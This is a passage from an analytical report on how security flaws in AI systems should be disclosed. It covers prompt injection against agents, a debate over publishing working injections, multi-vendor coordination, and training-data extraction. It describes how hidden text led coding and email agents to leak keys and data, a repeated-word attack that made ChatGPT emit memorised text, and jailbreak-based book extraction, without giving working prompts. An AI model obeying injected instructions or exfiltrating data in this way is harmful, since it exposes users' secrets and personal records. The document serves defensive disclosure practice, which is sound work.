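As the earlier formula showed, an embargo that ends without a fix is useful only if someone acts during it. For a prompt injection, the vendor might block the route by which data could leave, limit the data the system can reach, or notify the most exposed customers.

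A finder should therefore ask the vendor early on which of these it plans to do and by when. The answer matters more than the number of days in a disclosure policy. If Microsoft tells a finder that it will block outside images in three weeks, waiting until then to publish spares users a period when attackers know about the outlet and can still use it. If a vendor replies that its agent is meant to have unrestricted internet access, there is no fix to wait for, and the finder can warn users the next day, even if the policy allows 120 days.

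Vendors often give no clear answer, as Rehberger and Permiso both found, so the finder still needs a deadline. Allowing 45 or 90 days is reasonable for closing an outlet, since blocking an image or a command is ordinary programming work. Such a deadline makes no sense for curing prompt injection itself, and a vendor that asks for more time to find a cure is asking for an indefinite embargo.

The finder also doesn't have to release everything on the same day. In the earlier example of the email assistant, warning users without revealing the method did more good than either full publication or silence, but that assumed thieves were already using the attack. If nobody is using it, even a vague warning may send skilled attackers to look for the weakness, so a few weeks of silence can be better while the vendor closes the outlet. However, it is hard to be confident that nobody is using an attack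 that leaves the victim no visible sign.

Some vendors will say they have fixed an injection when they have only blocked its wording. The finder can check by rewording the injection and trying again. If the new version still gets data out, users are in the same danger as before, and announcing a fix would make things worse by persuading them to reconnect their mailboxes.

### What users need to know

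A user deciding whether to keep an agent connected to her files needs to know which product and feature the attack works on, what kind of text can carry it, which of her data the agent can reach, and how the data gets out. She also needs to know whether a setting blocks that route and whether the vendor has already blocked it. For Copilot Cowork, a useful warning that she could follow without seeing an injection might have been: "Until Microsoft changes this, don't let the agent read files from strangers, and don't open its emails in a program that loads outside images."

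General advice is a poor substitute for a report about a specific product. OpenAI recommends using Atlas's agent while logged out of websites where possible, reading confirmation requests carefully, and giving narrow instructions instead of asking the agent to take "whatever action is needed" with one's email. This is sensible, but reading confirmation requests carefully would not have protected a user from the Cowork leak, because Cowork didn't ask for confirmation before emailing the user herself. She could have learned that only from a report about Cowork.

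Business customers need somewhat more detail. A company with 5,000 employees has to decide whether to turn a feature off for everyone, and its security staff may want to see the attack work on their own set-up first. They also need to know what to look for in their records. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so an agent's failed attempts to use its tools can be an early sign of one. The finder can also help by publishing a list of the addresses to which the agent sent data, without publishing the injection itself.

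The vendor needs the exact wording of the attack, as Permiso's first report shows, and an independent researcher who doubts the finding may need it too. Both can get it privately. An ordinary user gains almost nothing from the wording, except perhaps a more vivid sense that the danger is real, and she can get that from the story of an agent that resigns its user's job.

### Whether to publish working injections

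Security specialists disagree sharply about how to disclose prompt injections. Michael Bargury (2025), in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, argues that injections demonstrate a risk inherent in the technology rather than flaws to be patched. When a vendor blocks one injection, another often turns up the same day, so calling the problem "fixed" gives customers a false sense of safety. Private reporting then hides from customers how much risk the vendor has chosen to take.

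Bargury's own experience fits this view. In *First Public Confirmation of Threat Actors Targeting AI Systems* (2026), he wrote that his team had compromised every AI system it looked at within hours. Those systems may not be typical, but if they are close to it, an embargo on a single injection keeps very little from a competent attacker.

He would treat injections like malware. Security firms share each new virus publicly as soon as possible, "or rather its hash", a short fingerprint that identifies a file, instead of reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. That qualification weakens the comparison. A published hash helps defenders recognise a virus, and nobody can use it to infect a computer. The hash of an injection would be equally safe but nearly useless, because an attacker can change the hash by changing one word of the injection. A published injection has to be readable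 to help defenders much, which means attackers can read it too.

Bargury still sees a place for ordinary disclosure, because vendors can take risks without realising it, but he thinks reports should concern the agent's architecture instead of a specific prompt. An outlet is part of the architecture, so on his view a finder could give Microsoft time to deal with the Cowork images while freely telling the public that agents which read strangers' text can be hijacked.

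Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, agrees that these attacks can't be patched but concludes that publishing successful ones "does nothing to make anyone safer" (quoted in Miessler 2025, *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*). She argues that blocking even 50,000 prompts leaves a practically unlimited number of variations, while an attacker can vary one published prompt until something works. She says that security testers who put their prompts online endanger every client they have ever had.

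Daniel Miessler, who tests AI systems himself, replies that an incomplete defence can still be worth having. He also thinks attackers already know how to generate injections automatically, or soon will. People once made the same complaint, he adds, about Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks on ordinary software. He considers Cox's best argument to be that injections resemble zero-days, flaws with no patch, which most of the field agrees nobody should publish immediately. He rejects the comparison because defenders can still reduce the risk by learning how the attacks work.

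Miessler says that cutting risk by even 50 to 90 percent is significant, but how much this helps depends on the attacker. If a thief sends one email to each of a million people, a defence that stops 90 percent of injections spares 90 percent of the would-be victims. But if he sends twenty different injections to one company's finance director, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of working, at least one will work about 88 percent of the time. Published examples that help vendors build such a defence therefore help the general public more than they help people whom an attacker singles out.

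Kurakin and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to measuring what attackers gain. In some runs, the attacking agents started with a list of strategies, including examples that had worked on an older Gemini model. In others, they started with nothing, or with an empty list that grew each time an attack succeeded on the current target, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which the agents succeeded within 150 tries.

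| Attacker | No list | List from an older model | List of fresh successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 27 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65 | 66 | 95 |

The older list tripled the weaker attacker's successes but barely changed the stronger one's. Miessler's claim that attackers already know therefore looks right for strong attackers and old techniques. But fresh successes helped both attackers a great deal, which supports Cox's worry about varying a prompt that works. The scenarios resembled each other more than real targets would, so a published injection probably helps attackers less in practice. Still, the results are a reason to keep an injection private while it works on a current model, and to worry less about publishing it once the vendor has replaced that model.

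The two sides are also closer in practice than they sound. Miessler says that he and his friends describe new techniques but never publish the prompts that worked against actual customers. Cox has published a general method, in *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (Cox, 2026), for using substitute models to find attacks that carry over to a target. She acknowledges that attackers can use it too, and explains that she had spent more than a year warning the heads of AI security companies and that they had ignored her. A general method takes more work to copy than a prompt, but it also produces new attacks after the old ones stop working, so it isn't obviously safer to release.

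Dziemian and colleagues shared the 8,648 successful attacks from their competition selectively. They gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the whole collection to the UK and US government institutes that test AI. The public got the test environment and general descriptions of the strategies. This seems right for the strongest injections. The 44 in their test set that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, so publishing them would have put users of many products at risk.

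They did publish 95 injections that had worked against Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and failed against every closed model. Other researchers can use these injections to test defences, and publishing them poses little risk to the companies that took part. The risk is to people who use agents built on Qwen, and Alibaba can't update the copies that other people have downloaded.

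## Telling every party when a flaw spans several companies

An AI product usually contains parts from several companies, and the same part may be in many products. If a finder reports a flaw to one company, that company may be able to repair only part of it, and other companies with the same flaw may not learn of it. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition that tested models from several AI companies, so they could send each company the attacks that had worked on its models. Most finders have tested only one product and can only guess which other companies have the same flaw.

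### From the model provider to the patient

Suppose a software company sells dental practices an assistant that answers patients' emails. The language model comes from one company, and the connector, which lets the model read calendars and open web addresses, comes from another. A researcher finds that hidden text in an appointment request can make the assistant look up other patients' records and send them out through the connector.

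| Party | What it can change | What it must know | If it hears late | If it hears first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train and filter against such injections, for every product at once | The exact injection, the model and version, and the product it came through | Other products built on the model stay more exposed | It may block the wording, close the report and tell nobody |
| Connector maker | Stop the connector from opening any address the model chooses | Which function carried the data out | Every product with the connector keeps the outlet | Its new version can reveal the flaw before deployers install it |
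| Software company (the deployer) | Install the new connector; limit the assistant's access to records | Affected versions, and a workaround until the fix arrives | It learns of the flaw at the same time as attackers | It protects its own customers, but its competitors' customers stay exposed |
| Dental practices (its customers) | Switch the feature off; search their logs for leaks | The product, the feature, the dates and the signs of an attack | Records may leak, and old logs may be gone | Hundreds of people know before a fix exists, which is close to publication |
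| Patients | Nothing in the software; they can watch for fraud | Whether their records leaked, and what was in them | Fraudsters can use the records before patients are on guard | They worry about a leak that may never have happened |

The connector maker can fix the flaw most reliably, because closing the outlet works whatever the hidden text contains. But the researcher may not know that the assistant has a connector, since the assistant looks like a single product from outside. She would probably write to the software company or the model provider, and either would have to pass her report on to the connector maker.

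The patients have the most to lose and depend on everybody else to warn them. If a warning has to go through the provider, the connector maker, the software company and the practice, and each passes it on 80 percent of the time, it reaches the patients only 41 percent of the time. The researcher can avoid some of these handovers by telling several parties herself, but then more people know about the flaw before anyone has fixed it.

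### The rules for flaws with many vendors

Software security has faced this problem for decades, because thousands of programs can share one free component. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) came out of work by a US government agency and FIRST itself, an association of security response teams. Earlier standards had mostly covered cases with one finder and one vendor.

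The guidelines also describe upstream vendors, which supply downstream vendors, and peer vendors, which are at the same level, such as two companies that use the same component. In the dental example, the model provider and the connector maker are upstream of the software company, and rival makers of dental software are its peers.

FIRST wants vendors to prepare before anyone finds a flaw, by recording which outside components they use and setting up contacts with their suppliers and customers. When a report arrives, the parties should agree on a timetable, and the vendor should tell upstream and downstream companies at appropriate times. Vendors should get a reasonable embargo unless there is clear evidence that the flaw is already public or under attack. If a finder knows of only one affected vendor, either of them can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to find the others. All the vendors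 should use the same CVE number for a flaw in a shared component.

One of FIRST's examples shows how long a flaw can last when companies don't tell each other about it. Httpoxy, a weakness in the way many web servers pass information to programs, was first noticed in 2001 and rediscovered over the years, but nobody investigated it widely across other companies' products until an exploit appeared in 2016. It then received 14 CVE numbers.

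A vendor can also fix a flaw without realising that its customers need to know. In June 2015, the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption component, fixed a bug that nobody recognised as a vulnerability until May 2016. Companies that had installed the whole new version were safe, but those that had copied only the fixes with CVE numbers stayed exposed for eleven months.

FIRST describes a compromise for flaws that affect too many vendors to keep secret easily. The finder or vendor announces which product is affected, the worst that could happen and when more details will follow, but gives no hint of how to exploit the flaw. On 28 April 2016, for example, the OpenSSL team announced that it would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May, which gave downstream companies five days to find the affected machines and make sure the right staff would be at work.

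The maker of the dental assistant could likewise tell practices on Thursday to expect an important update on Tuesday. If no update is coming, the maker has to tell them what to switch off.

### How the risk of a leak grows

Any recipient can leak the report by accident, through a dishonest employee, or by publishing a fix that reveals the flaw. Suppose each recipient has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking the method during a 90-day embargo. If the finder tells eight model providers, the chance of at least one leak is about 15 percent. If she also tells 200 deployers on the first day, it rises to over 98 percent.

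She can reduce this risk by telling the deployers later. If a leak is equally likely on any day and the deployers hear only five days before publication, the total risk falls to about 32 percent. Five days is too short to redesign a connector but long enough to install a new version or switch a feature off, so she should first tell the companies that have to write code. She can also withhold the method from the deployers, who don't need it, so that a leak from one of them need not give attackers much.

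FIRST suggests that groups that share such information could expel members who leak it. That gives companies a reason to be careful, but the group has to know who leaked, which is difficult when 208 companies have the same document. Sending each company a slightly different version would help identify the leaker.

### Three hijacked coding agents

Three large companies paid for reports of an attack that hijacked their coding agents, but none issued a warning that customers' security software could detect. The researcher Aonan Guan found the attack with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. It worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and the Copilot agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

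All three agents work with GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically on a software project. They read titles, problem reports and comments, some of which strangers can write. Guan put instructions in this text and made each agent reveal access keys or other secrets. The agents from Anthropic and Google posted keys in comments on the project, where other people could read them.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens. Guan confirmed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, paid him $100 and updated the security section of its documentation. GitHub at first called its case a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March. Google paid an undisclosed amount.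 None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number.

Project owners who had pinned an agent to an older version were the most obvious group left uninformed. Developers often pin a tool so that an update can't unexpectedly break their work, but a pinned tool doesn't receive fixes either. Public advisories are meant to inform people like them. Automatic scanners couldn't alert their security staff, because scanners look for CVE numbers and none had been assigned.

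Owners who did update also needed a warning, because a new version doesn't cancel a key that somebody has already stolen. They should have searched old comments for leaked keys and replaced any they found, which only they could do. The people who used their software were at risk too, because a stolen GitHub token with the necessary permissions can let an attacker alter a project's code. Makers of similar agents could have tested their own products, but they had no advisory either.

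A note in the documentation would reach new customers who read it before installing the agent, but those who had installed it the previous summer would have little reason to check the documentation again.

The Next Web notes that prompt injection fits awkwardly into the CVE system because available defences are only partial. But a company can issue an advisory without having a complete fix. The advisory could state that versions before a certain date may have posted access keys in comments, and that owners should update and replace their keys. Anthropic's Git connector has had three CVE numbers for flaws that attackers could exploit through the projects it processed, so the company has already seen such flaws catalogued.

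The article doesn't report any thefts by criminals using Guan's attack on these three agents, so the companies' decision not to publish may not have harmed users. But the companies couldn't have known that when they made the decision, and an owner who didn't know about the attack was unlikely to look for evidence of it.

### Cursor and shared responsibility

The vendor may also dispute that it is responsible for a flaw. In December 2025, Mindgard reported that the coding assistant Cursor could run a malicious program as soon as a developer opened a folder containing it. An attacker only had to name the program after Git, a common tool that Cursor looks for when it opens a project. This is an ordinary software flaw rather than a prompt injection, because the attack doesn't rely on a model following malicious instructions.

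According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, staff at the bounty platform HackerOne reproduced the problem. Cursor still had not issued a fix or advisory more than six months and nearly 200 releases later, so Mindgard published the details. Cursor then told the press that the report fell outside both its bounty and its definition of a security issue. Under Cursor's "shared responsibility" model, customers have to assess the risk of every project they open.

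Shared responsibility is reasonable when each side knows its part, as when a company that rents out servers secures the building and its customers choose their own passwords. But developers routinely open unfamiliar projects to find out whether the code is safe, and Cursor didn't warn them that opening one could run a program. Mindgard lists several Git tools whose makers had fixed versions of the same mistake, usually by having the software look for Git only in a trusted place. A complete fix therefore seems to have been available, unlike with prompt injection.

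Cursor recommended a setting called Workspace Trust for people who work with untrusted projects. Mindgard says the setting is off by default, its restricted mode disables the AI features, and Cursor hasn't shown that it blocks this attack. Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems and benefits from the publicity, but anyone with Cursor could check most of these claims.

Even if Cursor is right about who is responsible, its silence is hard to defend. A vendor that leaves a risk to its customers has all the more reason to tell them about it, because nobody else will deal with it. FIRST advises a vendor that doesn't fix a reported flaw to publish a statement explaining why. Such a statement in January would have let customers turn on the setting, ask whether it worked or choose another product.

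Cursor acknowledged that it should have told Mindgard of its decision directly. Mindgard would then have known not to wait for a fix and could have warned users months earlier. It probably waited too long anyway. It gave Cursor more than six months, even though users could avoid the flaw by not opening strangers' projects in the program. It gave Moonshot 47 days over a jailbreak that users could do little about.

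### Jailbreaks common to several chatbots

CERT/CC has also tried to coordinate the disclosure of jailbreaks. Its note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other affected seven of the eight. The note explains the general idea behind each technique but doesn't include a working prompt. CERT/CC rates the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but considers the risk greater because they worked on so many services.

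CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025, but the vendors it lists as notified had different amounts of warning. It notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, which gave the first five 50 days, Meta 38 and X 17. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but has no entry for notifying Microsoft.

Restarting the embargo for each newly discovered company would have been fairer to X but worse for everyone else. If a coordinator found one more affected company every month, a 45-day embargo would never end. A single end date is better if the coordinator spends the first few days looking for other affected companies.

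DeepSeek is the only one of the seven notified vendors with a statement on record. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and its entry lists it as "not affected" by the jailbreak that, according to the note, did affect it. The note reports that various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but lists the status of the other six as unknown. A business that uses one of these chatbots can't tell from the note whether the provider fixed anything.

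Three months earlier, the CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) covered a jailbreak reported in a single company's model. That time the vendor replied. In a statement recorded by Cullen, who wrote the note, the company thanked the finder and said it was working to make its models more robust. Two notes are too few to establish a pattern, but a company may well feel less pressure to answer when it is one of seven than when it is named alone.

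Publishing the shared jailbreaks still did some good, because providers missing from the list could test their own models. The note gave attackers only a general idea to start from. But almost nobody harmed by a jailbreak could have used the warning, so its value depended on what the providers did with it.

### Proposals for standard reports and a coordination centre

Researchers have proposed several ways to make this less haphazard. Cattell and colleagues, who object to using CVE numbers for AI, propose an alternative called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Developers would state both in an extended model card, a public document describing what the model is for. An automated process would check whether a reported flaw can be reproduced, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

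Cattell and colleagues want the panel because either side can mislead the public. A finder can make a few ordinary mistakes look like a serious flaw, while a vendor can dismiss a real flaw with statistics that nobody outside the company can check. Participants in an early trial at the hacker conference DEF CON received model cards and backed their reports with statistics, and an independent panel was there to decide disputes.

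A panel could have helped with Cursor. A company that writes its own scope can exclude whatever it doesn't want to fix, but the proposal lets the scope grow to include common uses the developer didn't foresee, and opening an unfamiliar project is surely one of them. The approach is less helpful for a flaw shared by eight companies, because each has its own model card and the same answer could be a flaw under one card and permitted under another.

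*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel (2025), summarises a proposal by 34 authors that deals more directly with shared flaws. Finders would fill in a standard report with the affected system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, they would add how often the bad answer appears. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules.

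A Disclosure Coordination Center would then pass each report to everyone it concerns. Longpre and Appel list data suppliers, system developers, sites that host models, app developers, distribution platforms and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, which the centre would set for sensitive flaws and could extend if a company needed more time.

This order suits a flaw that companies can repair before anyone else has to act. In the dental example, the practices and the patients aren't on the list, so they would hear when the general public does, after the delay. If attackers were already stealing records, the practices could switch the feature off, but they would be among the last to know. The centre would need a separate, faster way to send a warning that leaves out the attack method.

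### FLARE-AI and who receives its reports

The same researchers have since built part of this system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security bodies and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously. Eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but they found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The number of fields ranged from 7 on OpenAI's bounty form to 53 on one run by MITRE. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the flaw was already public, which a recipient needs to know to decide how urgent it is.

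The researchers then designed a common form, FLARE-AI, with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. People who report flaws generally wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted a detailed one. FLARE-AI requires about six answers and offers up to 30 fields, showing only those relevant to the flaw. In some sessions, security researchers tried reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

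The form produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The finder can download it without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, or send it to recipients chosen from a list the program suggests. Longpre and colleagues describe automatic delivery to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

Delivery was much more limited when the tool launched on 1 July. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) call the tool a demo and say that reports go only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them, which they don't name. If a user chooses any other organisation, the tool adds it to a list but doesn't send it anything.

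CERT/CC is the clearest example of a working connection. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for handling flaw reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC specialists will review each report and, if disclosure seems warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes, which the users of the three coding agents never got.

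FLARE-AI is therefore already useful, though mainly as another way to reach CERT/CC. Until more recipients confirm that they accept its reports, a finder should also download the file and send it to each affected company. Otherwise she might wait 45 days for an answer from a company that never received the report.

### Whether one routing system can serve every attack

All four kinds of attack can probably share one reporting form, but they need different rules for choosing who receives the report. Longpre and colleagues explain that when a finder names an affected model, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to the model's developer and to relevant coordinators and databases. This works fairly well for a jailbreak, because model providers can do most of the repair. A working prompt for a weapon-related jailbreak would still need the narrower handling proposed for a clearinghouse, since the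 prompt serves no purpose in an incident database.

Naming the model works less well for prompt injection. In the dental example, it would direct the finder to the model provider, but the connector maker could make the best repair. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through a chain of suppliers to future work, understandably, since few deployers publish a list of the components they use. Until they do, it may be best for the finder to report the flaw to the deployer and ask it to forward the report and say who received it.

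Who receives a report also matters when the report itself can do harm. If a model reproduces a stranger's phone number, sending a report that quotes the number to ten organisations makes the leak worse. FLARE-AI scans written answers for personal information, which should catch many phone numbers but may miss details that identify someone only to people who know them.

Companies that receive a report of a model extraction attack can use the attack against a competitor. Longpre and colleagues' example report describes how to recover one layer of some OpenAI models, and includes the mathematical method and a reference to working code. Other model providers need to know about the attack because it may work on their own models, but they also have the most to gain from using it on OpenAI. FLARE-AI is designed to give developers full technical details and public databases only public information,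 which would protect OpenAI from the public but not from its competitors.

FLARE-AI already makes one exception to its common route, for reports involving sexual images of children. The form directs the finder to specialised authorities instead, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The form could extend this approach by asking two more questions near the start: who would be harmed, and whether those people could protect themselves if warned. For the dental assistant, the answers would lead to an early warning to the practices that leaves out the injection. For a leaked phone number, the number would be removed from every copy of the report except the provider's.

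Better routing would also leave more organisations holding reports of unfixed flaws. Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting such information in one place could attract attackers. FLARE-AI partly avoids this risk by not storing reports centrally, but each recipient still keeps a copy. CERT/CC has long experience of keeping reports secret, while a small app developer may leave one in a shared mailbox, where its own AI assistant might be able to read it.

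## Training-data extraction and the people whose text was memorised

A language model can memorise a private individual's phone number and a novelist's best-known chapter, and the same technique may extract both. The individual would rather nobody published the result, but the novelist may want it published at once because it is evidence that the developer copied her book.

### How researchers recognise memorised text

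A model has memorised a text if training stored it in the model's parameters exactly enough for the model to reproduce it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two tests for this. A training text is "discoverably" memorised if the model produces it when prompted with the passage that came just before it in the training data. It is "extractably" memorised if somebody who has never seen the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. A developer can easily run the first test, while the second describes what an attacker can achieve.

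An outsider also has to show that the model didn't invent the text, since models readily make up plausible phone numbers and paragraphs. The usual test is a long exact match. Nasr and colleagues required at least 50 tokens in a row, or roughly 38 words. They had checked news articles written after the main training collections existed and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled that length to be safe.

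OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the researchers compared its answers with nine terabytes of public web text. This comparison misses anything outside that collection. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them online, whereas the automatic check had found 70.

A model can memorise text that isn't famous. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extracted hundreds of passages from GPT-2, each of which appeared in only one training document.

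### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT

ChatGPT at first seemed to have memorised almost nothing. When Nasr and colleagues tried the methods that had worked on other models, only 0.02 percent of its output belonged to copied passages. On 11 July 2023, one of them noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when asked to repeat a single word forever. After several hundred repetitions, it often began producing unrelated text, some of it copied from the training data. They suspect that the repetition acted like the marker that separates documents during training, so the model stopped following the conversation and began a new document.

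The researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including computer code, paragraphs from novels and a website's terms of service. They estimated that someone who spent more could extract about a gigabyte, though this assumes that a pattern they had seen in a different model also holds for this one.

They also searched 15,000 outputs of the attack for personal details and checked whether those details appeared in the web text. They found memorised details in 16.9 percent of the outputs. The share that exposed a private person may be smaller, because the search included fax numbers and web addresses, and the researchers mention only "dozens of individuals". Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8 percent contained real ones, so a stalker who obtained an address this way would have had good reason to trust it.

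By 31 July the researchers had realised that the strange text was training data. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and published it on 28 November, after the customary 90 days. Other people had independently noticed the odd behaviour in early August and posted about it, but they hadn't realised where the text came from, so the embargo mainly concealed that it was training data.

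### Blocking a request without removing the text

OpenAI blocked the attack, and ChatGPT refused the request when 404 Media tried to repeat it for its article, *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. However, the researchers wrote in their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, that a filter against repeated words would stop only this one prompt. The model would still contain the memorised text, and a different prompt might extract it.

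A chatbot's refusal to reproduce a text is weak evidence that it hasn't memorised it. In one experiment, researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had revealed under attack and gave it each one without the last 50 tokens. ChatGPT supplied the missing words in only 3.5 percent of cases, although it had already produced all of the passages in full. A closely related OpenAI model with less training as a chatbot supplied them in 75 percent of cases.

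*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's chatbot training and recover thousands of training examples. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that combining several prompts and several versions of a model could double the risk of extraction, so any single test gives only a minimum estimate of that risk.

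Even retraining the model, the more reliable way to remove memorised text, may not be enough. Removing duplicate documents from the training data only slightly reduced the total amount of text that Nasr and colleagues could extract.

Ninety days is enough time for a provider to block a request but probably not to retrain a large model. As with prompt injection, a finder shouldn't announce a fix when the provider has only blocked one version of the attack. In November 2023, a finder could accurately have said that ChatGPT now refused the request, but not that OpenAI had removed the personal data.

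### Extracting whole books

Researchers can calculate how likely an open-weight model is to produce a passage without waiting for it to do so. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did this for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). At every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities. If each token has a 90 percent chance, for example, the whole passage has a chance of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

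Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if a model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of reproducing it, or about one in 1,000 attempts. To check this threshold, they tested the models on books published after their training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations came close to the threshold.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but memorised passages covered about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter book and 49 percent of *The Alchemist* in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, the model generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. Memorised passages covered less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. The model had memorised only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from the collection that contained these books, an average that hides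 the differences between them.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested these safeguards on the models behind four chatbots in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They supplied part of a book's opening, asked the model to continue it word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. The other two models refused until the researchers used a known jailbreak, which involves resubmitting a request with random changes to its wording.

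The researchers then measured how much of the book they had recovered. They counted only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words, in the right order, and divided the total by the length of the book. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Altered requests before it complied | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
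| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Each row describes a single run, and the settings differed between models, so Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the models. For example, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but they extracted more from it when they restarted at each chapter and repeated requests it had refused. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. Most of their experiments on books still in copyright recovered 10 percent or less. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

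On 9 September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their results and said they would publish after 90 days. The first three acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, though there is no evidence that the report was the reason. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

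### What courts have made of memorised text

Extraction can show that a developer trained a model on a book and that the model still contains parts of it. The legal consequences are less clear. In the United States, developers argue that training is fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. By January 2026, courts there had decided two suits by authors, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both courts found that training can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. Neither court therefore decided what happens when an author has that evidence.

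Cooper and colleagues think a model that has memorised much of a book may count as a copy or an adaptation of it, although US courts hadn't accepted this argument. A US court can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work and might even order a model to be destroyed. But the researchers' results also help developers. A court normally lets authors sue as a group only if their cases raise the same legal and factual questions, and memorisation varies so much from book to book that many authors may have to prove their cases separately.

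A German court went further in a case that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA argued that ChatGPT had returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple questions (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). On 11 November 2025 the court largely ruled for GEMA. It treated both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics shown to users as reproductions (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, 2025). European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception covered only assembling the training data, not training the model itself.

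The Munich court reached this conclusion by comparing the training data with the outputs, much as Nasr and colleagues had done. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who typed the simple questions, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*. Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against a developer is weaker if someone needed thousands of prompts to get the text. A researcher who publishes an extraction should state how many attempts it took and whether it required a jailbreak, because a court may give those details as much weight as the number of copied words.

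The ruling isn't final, as the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Meanwhile, the EU's Court of Justice is considering Like Company v. Google Ireland, which is about a chatbot's use of press articles. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) note that the EU court could use the case to set a test for infringing AI outputs, and urge it to be cautious.

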